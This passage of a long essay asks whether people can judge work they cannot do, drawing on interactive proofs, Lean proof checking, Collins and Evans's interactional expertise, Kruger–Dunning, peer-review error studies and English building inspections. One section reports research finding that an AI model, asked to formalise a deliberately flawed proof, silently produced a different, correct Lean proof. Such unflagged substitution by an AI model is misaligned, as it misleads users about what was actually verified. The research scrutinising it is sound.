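Here a man who cannot see colours recognises a friend who can, whereas Socrates argued in the *Charmides* that only a doctor can recognise a doctor. But ten right answers show only that the friend can tell the balls apart, and she might be doing it by a tiny scratch on one of them. The man has to look for scratches before he can conclude that the balls differ in colour. He can do this without colour vision, as long as he thinks of it.

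Computer scientists call an exchange like this an interactive proof if someone making a true claim can nearly always convince the checker, while someone making a false claim has only a small chance of doing so. The checker can reduce that chance by asking more questions. The chance stays small whatever strategy a liar uses, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. This answers Wentworth's worry about adversaries for the claims that have interactive proofs.

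Around 1990, complexity theorists proved that interactive proofs exist even for claims with no known short certificate, such as "no seating plan works for this guest list". Adi Shamir then extended the result to every question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The checker needs only coin tosses and a manageable amount of arithmetic. But the person trying to convince the checker may need an impractical amount of computing power, and somebody has to put the claim in exact mathematical form before the questioning can start.

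### What a proof assistant checks

Proof assistants let people check long mathematical arguments that they could not follow themselves. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows logically from earlier ones. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a component called the kernel does the final check. Someone with only school mathematics could download a thousand-page Lean proof, run the program and find out whether it passes.

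A passing proof is good evidence even if its author is unreliable. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a library of proofs whose maintainers are prepared to take work from careless or even malicious contributors, because the kernel rechecks everything. This is far more than a client can usually get from a builder. A surveyor who finds nothing wrong with a house may have missed something, but a proof that passes has no invalid step unless the kernel itself is faulty. (The user should also make sure that the author has added no assumptions of their own and hasn't used "sorry", Lean's keyword for a gap in a proof.)

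The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted. Suppose a mathematician means to prove something about every number between 3 and 5, but mistypes the condition as "greater than 5 and less than 3". No number meets that condition, so almost any claim about all such numbers is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers, so a formula that looks right in ordinary arithmetic may mean something else. To check the statement, a person needs to know what the theorem should be and how Lean would express it. This fits the moderate version of the same-competence claim, since the checker needs part of the mathematician's competence but doesn't have to be able to find the proof.

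The people who run Lean's leaderboard for AI systems promise a careful review of each new problem submitted, while a program verifies the solutions.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents ten results that the company says solve, or make substantial progress on, long-standing problems. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the results run to 249 pages and each comes with a Lean proof. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel and only wants to know whether the results are true could skip most of those pages, but would still have to compare each formal statement with the problem it is meant to solve.

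### When the machine checks a different proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI published a paper arguing that they do not, together with a Lean proof. According to OpenAI's figures in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

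Lean had not checked the argument in the paper, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They begin with a much simpler theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The theorem is true, but they wrote a bad proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Anyone can catch the mistake by trying *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn this proof into Lean, it produced a correct proof using the correct factorisation, and Lean passed it. A user who saw only that the Lean proof had passed might have concluded that the original argument was correct.

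Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. The paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives of the input (roughly, four more levels of information about how it changes), while the matching Lean proof needs five and so establishes something weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

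If so, someone who only wants to know the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem can probably ignore the mismatch. It matters more to mathematicians who want to learn the method or use an intermediate result from the paper, because Lean may never have checked that result. Similarly, if an engineer certifies that a house will stand but the owner's drawings show beams in the wrong places, the owner can live there safely, but it would be dangerous to use the drawings to decide which wall to knock down.

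Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because the prose can be ambiguous in so many ways. I put less weight on this than on their examples because, like Wentworth's halting program, it concerns a method that would have to work on every possible text. It doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate, and authors can write more clearly if a reader complains.

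### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that one model wrote them all during an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could be flawed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, by the repository's count, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

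OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two relied on a construction affected by the same error. Lean is good at catching this kind of error, since the next step would normally fail to follow.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint. Lean would help less with some of these. It can detect a step that doesn't follow from the hypotheses, but even when the proof is valid, a hypothesis may make the result uninteresting, or an earlier theorem may be credited to the wrong person.

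Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the majority that have no Lean proof. Readers have to work through those arguments themselves, which may be difficult. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. According to Infobae, which reports both views, Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Depending on how the model failed, this could help readers estimate how often it produces a convincing but wrong proof, and so how much to trust an unchecked one.

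OpenAI also says that its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Outsiders can do even less to check this claim. Hindustan Times reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof unpublished while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the committee is convinced that the proof is correct and releases it, everyone else has to rely on the company's word or the committee's.

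### Doing the hard work beforehand

In his 2025 essay, Wei points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. Marking an answer to a competition maths problem is trivial with the answer key. Reading somebody's code to see whether it works is tedious, but if someone has already written a good set of tests, the checker can run them instead. Leetcode, a website with programming exercises, marks its users' solutions this way.

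The advance work still takes competence, since the person who writes an answer key has to be able to solve the problems, but many people without that competence can then use it. Suppose a mathematician takes ten hours to write a key, and marking an exam script takes half an hour without it and one minute with it. For one script, writing the key wastes time. It saves time overall from the twenty-first script on, and for a thousand scripts it reduces the work from 500 hours to about 27, of which a clerk could do all but the first ten.

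A client who commissions a single house is like someone with one script to mark. Writing detailed tests for that house alone would probably cost too much, and the client couldn't write them anyway. But somebody may already have written tests for many clients to use. The shopper in the earlier example can check a grocery scale easily because other people have made an accurate one-kilogram weight and decided how large an error to allow.

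Answer keys also become less useful if the people being tested have seen them. A student who has memorised the key will get full marks without understanding anything, and a programmer who knows which tests the client will run can write a program that passes them and fails on everything else. Freivalds' checker avoids this by tossing the coins after receiving the answer. Similarly, an examiner can keep the questions secret, and a client can avoid announcing which socket the electrician will test.

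### Problems that nobody has written down

Complexity theory compares the cost of making and checking once somebody has stated the problem exactly. Clients often haven't got that far.

In a later discussion of Wentworth's views, one reader explained the difference with the example of buying a refrigerator. Counting all the seating plans that work for a long guest list may take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can describe a method, which is to try every plan and count the ones that work. Nobody can describe a computation, even a hopelessly slow one, that would tell a shopper which refrigerator is best for them given everything they care about in the long run. More computing power wouldn't solve the shopper's problem, so theorems about P and NP don't apply to it. If the shopper could write down a formula that scored every refrigerator correctly, the problem would be easy, because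 they could score them all and buy the best one.

Wentworth makes a similar complaint about software from a contractor. Mathematical tools can prove that a program does what its specification requires, but he thinks that writing the specification usually takes at least as much work as writing the program, even when he understands what he wants well enough to express it. For some programs this seems too pessimistic. A program that sorts a list has to return the same items in the right order, which takes two lines to specify, however complicated the program is. A requirement like "the website should be easy for my customers to use" is harder to specify. The website's owner could recognise many failures on sight, but would struggle to write a formal specification that excluded them all.

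Talking to the builder may help, but another reader warned that a programmer's customer can correctly reject one version of an app after another and still not know how to ask for what they want. The customer depends on the programmer to raise questions they wouldn't have thought of. The same can happen to someone who asks an architect for a comfortable house but has never heard of ventilation.

Even with a good specification, a proof covers only the calculation. An engineer might prove that a beam of a certain size and grade of timber will carry the heaviest likely snowfall, and a computer could check every step of the proof. The owner would still need to check that the builder had used such a beam. The owner could measure it with a ladder and a tape, but might need somebody who knows about wood to recognise the grade.

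## Can someone judge work well without being able to do it?

Aristotle left open whether someone who has studied medicine without practising it judges doctors well, but researchers can test this. Sociologists and psychologists have compared people who can do a piece of work with people who have only talked about it or watched it. Other researchers have planted mistakes in a piece of work and counted how many the experts found.

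Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, gave the best-known account of what an outsider can learn. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in its language alone. A tiler has contributory expertise. Someone with only interactional expertise could follow two tilers' argument about adhesive and raise a sensible objection, but would tile a bathroom badly.

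Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that someone who has never picked up a tile can understand tiling well enough to make technical judgements about it, by learning the language of tiling from people who speak it. They accept that a group's language depends on what the group does, so there would be no language of tiling if nobody tiled. Their first example was Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently about a world in which she could do very little. They admit that this is weak evidence, because Sacks was writing about her for another purpose.

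The strongest version of their claim is that someone who has only talked with practitioners can become indistinguishable from them in any test that uses only language. They call this a conjecture that may be wrong, and say they did not really believe it when they began testing it on blind people.

This kind of fluency takes a long time to acquire. Collins learned to talk like a gravitational-wave physicist over nearly ten years of close contact with people in the field. A client could probably train as a bricklayer in less time than it would take to become this fluent about one house.

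Collins and Evans argue that reading a field's papers isn't enough to judge them. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his early, disputed sightings of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Specialists ignored it, but an outsider who found it in a library couldn't have known that, because it looked like any other scientific paper. Collins and Evans make the same point about parents who read up on the MMR vaccine and came to believe that it causes autism. The parents cared a great deal, but they didn't know which papers the specialists took seriously.

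### The architect and the tiles

People often judge work without anything like ten years of immersion. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a reader's notes on Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, gives the example of an architect who can recommend tiles without ever having laid any. The two sociologists call this "technical connoisseurship" and describe it as "experience within the conventions of judgment rather than experience of the skill itself". The architect has seen hundreds of tiled floors, has heard tilers and clients complain about some of them, and knows what people in the trade count as a good job.

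Wine critics are a useful case for asking how accurate connoisseurs are, because few of them make wine and researchers have measured how far they agree. *A recommender network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (2024) cites studies of blind tastings in which the average correlation between experts' ratings ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. A correlation of 0 would mean that one expert's ratings didn't help predict another's, and 1 would mean that they predicted them perfectly.

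Suppose each critic's rating is the wine's real quality plus an independent error, and all the critics are equally accurate. Then the correlation between one critic's ratings and the real quality is the square root of the correlation between two critics' ratings. A correlation of 0.2 between critics would give about 0.45, and 0.5 would give about 0.71. So a single critic's rating is somewhat useful to a drinker, but the critic will often prefer the worse of two similar bottles. If critics share a prejudice, such as a liking for heavy reds, they may be less accurate than their agreement suggests.

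It isn't obvious that winemakers would agree with one another more. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning asked professional comedians to rate jokes for one of their tests, and even they varied considerably in what they found funny. Part of the trouble may be that questions of taste have no single right answer.

An architect judging tiles has an easier job in this respect, because people can agree on whether a tile is loose. An architect who recommends the wrong tile may get a complaint two years later and learn from it. A client who commissions only one house never gets enough of this feedback to become a connoisseur.

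### Passing for an insider

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with the imitation game, which they adapted from Alan Turing's test for computers. A judge types questions to two people. One belongs to a particular group and answers honestly, while the other pretends to belong. The judge, who normally belongs to the group too, then guesses which one is pretending. According to *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021), judges can ask as many questions as they like but typically ask six to eight.

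The first experiments of this kind, in 2004, involved colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, who can name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. Collins and Evans expected colour-blind people to do well at passing for people with normal colour vision, because they have spent their lives hearing them talk about colour. They expected people without perfect pitch to do badly at pretending to have it, because it is rare and most people have never spent much time among those who have it.

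The results fitted this expectation. In an interview quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?*, Collins says that colour-blind people were indistinguishable from colour perceivers. The paper on the experiments, *Experiments with interactional expertise*, reports that judges could pick out people who had not been immersed in a group's language.

Later experiments with blind people followed the same logic. In one condition, a sighted person pretended to be blind in front of a blind judge, and in the other, a blind person pretended to be sighted in front of a sighted judge. The blind participants were more successful at pretending. This makes sense if people learn by listening, since blind people hear sighted people talk all day, while many sighted people know almost no one who is blind.

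However, a small experiment can't support the word "indistinguishable." Suppose judges could pick out the pretender 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With twenty judges, an experimenter might require at least fifteen correct answers before ruling out luck, since guessing would produce that many only about 2% of the time. The judges would reach fifteen in only about a quarter of such experiments. In the others, the experimenter would probably report that the judges couldn't tell the difference.

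Arsal and colleagues describe two further weaknesses. Some participants in the blindness study played more than one role, but the analysis treated their answers as independent. The judge also compares two people, so a pretender may pass just because the genuine member gave poor answers.

In their version of the game, Arsal and colleagues had eight blind and eight sighted people each describe their thoughts while crossing a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Judges then read the accounts one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. Some of the judges were sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around. These specialists had never crossed a street blind, but they had spent years with people who had. Their task was closer to a client's problem than the original game is, because they had to recognise a fake rather than produce one. Arsal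 and colleagues conclude that people can acquire the relevant knowledge through immersion.

### The sociologist and the nine physicists

Collins also took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions, and Collins and another physicist each answered them. One question, part of which Rivelles (2006) quotes, was about the sensitivity of a spherical detector. Nine researchers in the field then read both sets of answers and tried to spot the real physicist. Seven were unsure and two chose Collins, according to *Faking it for physicists* (2006). (The physicist Chad Orzel, in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* (2006), has seven of the nine choosing Collins, which may be a garbled version of the same result. On either count, nobody seems to have got it right with any confidence.)

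The two votes for Collins mean little, since two people tossing coins would both have chosen him a quarter of the time. It is more impressive that seven specialists could not decide. But they compared Collins with only one physicist, and a livelier or more careful one might have been easier to spot.

The rules also helped Collins. He and Evans say that they banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones, edited the answers to remove signs of style and had the judges concentrate on substance. Some of this was necessary for a fair test, because otherwise a judge could have asked who supervised Collins's doctorate. The ban on mathematics is harder to defend. Collins and Evans argue that physicists don't do mathematics in meetings or when refereeing papers, and that many hardly need it at all. *Spot the physicist*, a review of their book in Physics World, questions this and reports that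 an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, when asked, said mathematics was central to his work.

A larger problem for a client is that Collins had to give answers a physicist would find convincing, but nobody asked him to find a mistake in a detector design. Someone might talk very well about foundations and still not notice that one is too shallow. The colour-blind participants are the clearest example, because they can talk about ripe tomatoes like anyone else but could not be relied on to pick the red ones out of a crate of green ones.

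Collins and Evans think interactional expertise makes peer review possible, since reviewers often assess work they could not have done themselves. The Physics World reviewer disagrees and argues that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the imitation game, because the physicist has experience of handling data and getting equipment to work. The physicist does seem likely to be better at finding errors in the data, but the sociologist might be better at noticing that a paper had ignored an objection everyone in the field was discussing.

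### A gap in the director's argument

Collins once found something like a fault. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves. LIGO's instruments send laser light along two arms to detect tiny changes in the arms' length. The team had built a prototype with 40-metre arms and was moving on to four-kilometre arms. Collins suggested that the team did not yet know enough about the noise that might drown out the signal.

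Barish's strong reply was that the prototype had already reduced noise nearly to the level the large instrument needed. Arms a hundred times longer would make up the remaining difference, he said, so no unknown source of noise could be big enough to stop the team.

Collins asked whether the prototype used power recycling, a technique that sends escaping light back into the instrument to strengthen the beam. Barish said that it had not, and that the large instrument would need it, so the large instrument would not be just a longer version of the prototype. Collins asked whether the new arrangement could add noise of its own, and Barish answered, "Of course." But he called this technical noise, meaning a problem that takes hard and boring work to solve rather than a fundamental obstacle.

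Here an outsider found a real gap in an expert's argument. He was building on the objections of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he understood them well enough to know what to ask next. Many clients would like to be able to do the same with an engineer. For example, an owner who has spent enough time around builders might ask whether the soil test covered the ground under the planned extension, and the engineer might have to admit that it didn't.

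The gap did not settle whether LIGO would work. Answering that required judging how hard it would be to remove the technical noise, and Collins writes that his kind of expertise "is not a sufficient basis to make judgments of this sort". He left the decision to Barish. About five years later, LIGO reached its design sensitivity, so the objection was not fatal. When Collins later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans now call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

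An outsider with this kind of fluency may therefore be better at finding questions than at knowing which answers should worry them. Finding questions still helps a client who can take them to a second engineer.

### Players and watchers

Sport allows a more direct comparison, because many people watch a game for a living without being able to play it well. Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed film of free throws to ten professional basketball players, ten practised watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten novices (*Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, 2008). Half the throws went in. The researchers stopped each clip at one of ten points, from 426 to 1,623 milliseconds after it began, and the viewer pressed a key for "in", "out" or "I don't know". The ball left the thrower's hand at 781 milliseconds, so anyone who answered correctly after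 a clip that stopped before then was either judging from the thrower's body movements or guessing.

The first two columns of figures are averages over all ten clip lengths, and the last two follow from them.

| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct, when they gave a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.67% | 3.83% | 29.50% | about 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.83% | 16.92% | 39.25% | about 72% |
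| Novices | 40.42% | 10.17% | 49.41% | about 80% |

The coaches and journalists gave about the same share of correct answers as the novices. They made more wrong predictions, though the groups were so small that this difference could be chance. The novices mostly waited to see the ball in the air, while the coaches and journalists predicted earlier and were often wrong. Years of watching may have made them more confident without making them better at this task.

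The players did better with less film. Their correct answers outnumbered their "don't knows" after 568 milliseconds of film, before the ball had left the hand. The watchers needed 710 milliseconds and the novices 781.

In the two longest clips, which ended when the ball was almost at the basket, the watchers and novices made hardly any mistakes. So the players' advantage was in predicting the result from the throw. A house owner can see whether the front door shuts, but judging a foundation means predicting how it will hold up, much as the novices had to predict the shot from a 500-millisecond clip.

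Aglioti and colleagues argue that playing causes this advantage. In a second experiment, they stimulated viewers' brains with magnetic pulses and measured the response in hand and forearm muscles. In both players and watchers, the response was stronger when they viewed basketball than when they viewed football. Only the players' muscles also responded distinctively, at particular moments, to throws that were going to miss. On this account, people who have made thousands of throws recognise a bad one partly by simulating the movement themselves.

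However, people who become professional players may have had unusually good eyes for movement to begin with. Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment that Aglioti and colleagues cite, in which people who learned a new movement became better at recognising it by sight, even if they had practised it without being able to see themselves.

The task also suits players, who have to make this prediction in a split second during every game. A coach has a whole season to decide whether somebody's throwing technique is sound. Coaches might do well at that, but the experiment didn't test this.

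Gymnastics judges are closer to a client's inspector, since their job is to score other people's performances. In *Gymnastic Judges Benefit from Their Own Motor Experience as Gymnasts* (2012), Alexandra Pizzera had 58 judges score videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. The judges who could perform the skill scored it more accurately than those who could not. As with the basketball players, the two groups may have differed in other ways. But they were all working judges, so the result suggests that having performed a skill helps people judge it, even when they already know the rules and have practised judging.

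### Marking other people's grammar

Free throws and balance beams test physical skills, and being able to do the work might help people judge it less when the work is mental. Kruger and Dunning tested this with grammar. In their Study 3, 84 Cornell undergraduates first took a twenty-question test, deciding whether part of a sentence was correct and, if not, choosing a better wording.

Four to six weeks later, the researchers invited back the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter. Each student received five tests completed by others, without an answer key, and estimated how many questions each person had got right. The average correlation between these estimates and the real scores was 0.66 for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones. Over the five tests, the weak students were off by a total of 17.4 questions and the strong ones by 9.2, or about 3.5 and 1.8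 questions per test.

If scores and estimates both follow a bell curve, a marker with a correlation of 0.37 will put two tests in the right order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.66, that rises to about 73%. So the weak students could tell good work from bad to some extent, and even the strong ones were far from reliable.

Marking a grammar test without an answer key is also close to the worst case for a non-expert. The student has to decide which wording is right, which takes the same knowledge as answering the question, so it would be surprising if weak students had marked well. With a key, most of the difference would presumably have disappeared.

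The students then looked at their own tests again and could change their estimates of how well they had done. The strong students raised theirs, apparently because they had seen that other people found the test harder than they had. The weak students had first placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, above 61% of their fellow students, when they were at the 10th. After looking at five other tests, including some much better than their own, they did not lower their estimates and if anything raised them slightly.

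### What the statistical criticism affects

Critics of Kruger and Dunning mostly object to the famous comparison between how well people did and how well they thought they did. Fortune (2023) explains the problem using percentiles. In one test, the lowest-scoring students thought they had done better than 62% of test-takers, and the highest-scoring students thought they had done better than 68%. These guesses are nearly the same, but students in the bottom quarter do better than only 12.5% of test-takers on average, so a guess of 62% is an overestimate of nearly 50 points.

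This pattern can appear even if weak students are no worse than strong ones at judging their own performance. Suppose nobody has any idea how they did, and everybody guesses that they did better than 65% of the others. The bottom quarter, who did better than 12.5% on average, will overestimate by 52.5 points. The top quarter, who did better than 87.5% on average, will underestimate by 22.5. On a chart, the weakest students would seem especially unaware of how they did.

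Kruger and Dunning foresaw part of this objection. They replied that a purely statistical effect would make the top and bottom groups wrong by the same amount, but the groups' errors differed. The errors also differ in the example, because everyone places themselves above the middle, so this reply is not enough.

The marking results are much stronger evidence. The students judged other people's tests, which had the same average and spread as the whole class's, and each student's estimates were compared with the real scores on those tests, so the arithmetic doesn't force the weak students to do worse. Because the test was short, some students will also have landed in the bottom quarter through bad luck, which should make the two groups look more alike than they are. The main reason for caution is that the groups were small.

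The criticism also mostly doesn't apply to the failure to revise, since that finding compares what the same students thought before and after. Some students had merely been unlucky and were right not to lower their opinion much, but that would hardly explain why the group did not lower it at all.

In a fourth study, Kruger and Dunning taught some students to solve a kind of logic problem after they had taken a test on it. Weak students who had the lesson became better at seeing how badly they had done. This is the most encouraging result for a client, because a short lesson was enough to improve the students' judgement.

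### Is the ability to do the work necessary?

People can clearly judge finished results that anyone can see, even if they couldn't produce them. Novices had no trouble telling whether a basketball shot would go in once the ball had almost reached the basket.

People who could do the work did better in every comparison here that asked judges to predict a result from the way someone worked or to mark an answer without a key. At least for these tasks, that is good evidence for the weak version of the same-competence claim, that being able to do the work helps a person judge it. It is not evidence for the strong version, that only people who can do the work can judge it. The weak students' marks were better than chance, and the gymnastics judges who could not perform the skill were still qualified judges.

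The moderate version fits these results fairly well. In the fourth study, a little relevant knowledge helped a lot. Collins had never built a detector but knew enough to see what the prototype had left untested. But none of these experiments shows that a fluent outsider can match a practitioner at finding hidden faults in real work, so a client should be careful about relying on an outsider to find them.

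### Experts looking for planted mistakes

If being able to do the work were enough to judge it well, experts should find most of the serious mistakes in work from their own field. Medical journals have tested this on their reviewers, many of whom publish research themselves.

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote up an imaginary trial of the drug propranolol as a treatment for migraine, containing ten major and thirteen minor deliberate errors. They sent it to the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 of 262 returned a review. Among the 199 who recommended a decision, the 15 who wanted to accept the paper had found about 17% of the major errors, the 67 who wanted it revised about 30%, and the 117 who wanted to reject it about 39%. On average, the 199 found roughly 34%. About two thirds of the reviewers missed that the results did not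 support the paper's conclusions.

Sara Schroter and colleagues found similar rates ten years later, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). They put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 *BMJ* reviewers. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper made only a small difference. The error they reported most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper.

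These figures may slightly understate how well the reviewers did. A reviewer who has found three fatal problems may stop reading carefully, or may not bother to list the fourth. And most of Baxt's reviewers reached a reasonable decision, since only 15 of 199 would have accepted the paper as it stood.

But the paper had ten major errors, which made it easy to reject. Suppose a reviewer has a 34% chance of noticing each major error, independently of the others. The chance of missing all ten is then less than 2%, so almost every reviewer would notice at least one. A house that is sound except for a shallow foundation is more like a paper with only one major error, which the same reviewer would miss 66% of the time.

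So being able to do a piece of work is not enough to judge it. The reviewers could probably have recognised most of these errors if someone had pointed to them, as Christiano says of laypeople and security holes. Perhaps they missed them because they were short of time, trusted the authors or were concentrating on another part of the paper. More competence in medicine would not necessarily have helped with any of these problems, but a checklist that made them look at how patients were assigned to treatments might have.

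The same goes for a client who pays one bricklayer to check another's wall. If the second bricklayer spends five minutes on the site and never looks at the damp barrier, his ability to build a wall matters less than it might seem.

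## How does a person who cannot build a house get a sound one?

The bricklayer checking another's wall needed someone to tell him to look at the damp barrier, and he needed to visit while it was still in view. Building codes are meant to provide for both. They list properties that a house must have, and inspectors visit while the builders are still at work.

Suppose that in October 2026 a client in England commissions a three-bedroom detached house on a clay plot. The house has to comply with *The Building Regulations 2010*, as amended, which cover structure, fire, damp, drains, ventilation and energy use, among other things. A building control body, which can be the local council or a registered private firm, checks whether the work complies. This client uses the council.

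| Stage | What somebody checks | Who checks it | Against what | What the client needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings and calculations | Whether the planned house would comply | Council | The regulations | What they want from the house |
| Foundation trench | Depth, width and ground | Council inspector | Drawings, and the soil on site | That the visit comes before the concrete |
| Damp barrier and drains | Position, slope and leaks | Council inspector | Drawings and regulations | That the visit comes before anyone covers them |
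| Frame and roof | Joists, steel and roof timbers | Council inspector | The engineer's calculations | That the visit comes before the boards and tiles |
| Wiring and pipes | Earth connections, cable insulation, leaks | Electrician and plumber | The wiring standard, a set water pressure | Whether the electrician is registered |
| Insulation | Type and gaps | Energy assessor, from photographs | The energy calculation | That the photographs should exist |
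| Air leakage and ventilation | Air flow | Tester with a fan and a meter | Published limits | That there should be a written result |
| Completion | Whether the house complies | Council | The regulations | That there should be a certificate |
| Handover | Doors, finishes, missing items | Client, perhaps with a surveyor | The contract | What the contract promised |

Most of the last column concerns dates and documents, which a client can learn in an evening.

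### Before anybody digs

The client's architect sends the council full plans, and the council has five weeks to decide unless both sides agree to extend this. It must approve the plans unless they are incomplete or too vague to judge, or they show that the house would break the regulations. If it refuses, it must give reasons.

The plans include whatever is needed to show compliance, such as an engineer's calculation for the roof beam. The engineer works out the heaviest likely load of tiles and snow, then chooses a size and grade of timber that can carry more than that. The client may not understand the calculation, but someone other than the designer can check it for mistakes before building starts.

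For some jobs, the client can give the council a simple notice and start without approved plans. This saves some time but removes one of the few checks made before anyone has paid for concrete. East Devon District Council's *Site inspections* recommends meeting the inspector at the start of the work, especially for these jobs.

The standard also depends on the date. According to the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *The Future Homes and Buildings Standards* (2026), stricter energy rules come into force on 24 March 2027. If the council receives this client's paperwork by then and work starts within the following year, the house can still follow the older rules. An inspector could then correctly pass a house that uses more energy than the new rules allow.

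The regulations also require builders and designers to be competent. Normally, whoever hires them has to take reasonable steps to check this, but for homeowners the regulations pass most of that duty to the contractor. If there is only one contractor, he seems to be responsible for checking his own competence. That is a weak check, though a homeowner might not do much better, for the reasons Socrates gave Critias. The contractor still breaks the regulations if he accepts work he isn't competent to do.

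### Why the inspector comes on Tuesday

Suppose a carpenter drives a nail through a cable. An electrician who sees the damage before the wall is plastered can replace the cable in half an hour. Once the plasterer has covered the wall, the damage is hidden, and someone has to locate it and cut into the finished wall to repair it.

The regulations deal with this by controlling when builders may cover their work. The builder must give the council at least two days' notice before starting. The council can then use regulation 16 of *The Building Regulations 2010* to name stages that the builder must report, and periods when the work "must not be covered up". It may only name stages it intends to inspect, and must choose them based on the risk of a breach if nobody inspects the work, so the client can't assume that an inspector will see everything.

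Runnymede Borough Council's *Inspection stages* recommends visits at several stages, including to inspect the trench, the foundation concrete, the damp-proof course, the first-floor joists, steel beams before the builder encases them, and roof timbers before the roofers cover them. Most visits need only one day's notice. Planning Portal's *On site approval* advises pausing work at such stages so that the council has time to inspect.

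Hart District Council's *Site inspections* explains that the inspector checks the depth and width of the trench before the concrete goes in. The client could do that with a tape measure. But East Devon's inspectors also check whether the ground can carry the load, which takes experience. If the inspector finds soft soil at the bottom, the builder may have to dig deeper, even if the trench matches the drawings and a client comparing the two would have passed it.

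Aristotle's householder had no way to check the roof beam, but an inspector can. Before the roofers cover it, the inspector can measure the beam, read the grade stamped on the timber, and compare both with the engineer's calculation. This takes a few minutes and gives much better evidence than living in the house for ten years.

Some checks are worth doing twice. Runnymede wants the drains tested while they are exposed and again after the builder has filled the trench. The second test is useful because the filling may crack a pipe or push it out of line.

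If the builder fails to report a stage, the council can order him to cut into the work or pull down enough of it for an inspector to see. The regulations make whoever is doing the work responsible for reporting, but Luton Borough Council's *Inspection schedule* tells homeowners that they are responsible for making sure somebody requests each inspection, and that the council may have work exposed at their cost if nobody does. A client who knows nothing about foundations can still call the council to ask whether anyone has booked the inspection.

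### Labels, photographs and meters

Some checks require little more than reading. CNC Building Control's *CNCD 063 Part F L O S New dwellings* (2022) gives an example in which the energy report specifies building blocks with a heat-loss rating of 0.15, where lower is better. On site, the inspector finds a different brand rated 0.3. The house does not pass until somebody redoes the calculation with the new blocks, and the builder may then have to add insulation elsewhere. The inspector can catch the substitution by comparing the name on the delivery with the name in the report, which the client could also do.

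Builders cover insulation with plasterboard soon after fitting it, so the guidance for new homes now asks for photographs. In *Photographic Evidence in Appendix B of Approved Document L Volume 1* (2023), the warranty provider NHBC explains that these should record the time and location, so that nobody can reuse pictures of a better-built house. Anyone on site can take them, but an energy assessor reviews them, and both building control and the owner should receive copies. They are a kind of certificate, but a weaker one than the two prime factors of a semiprime, because a photograph of one corner doesn't show how well the next is insulated. The builder also agrees the list of photographs before work starts and so knows where to be careful, but a client could visit unannounced and photograph other places.

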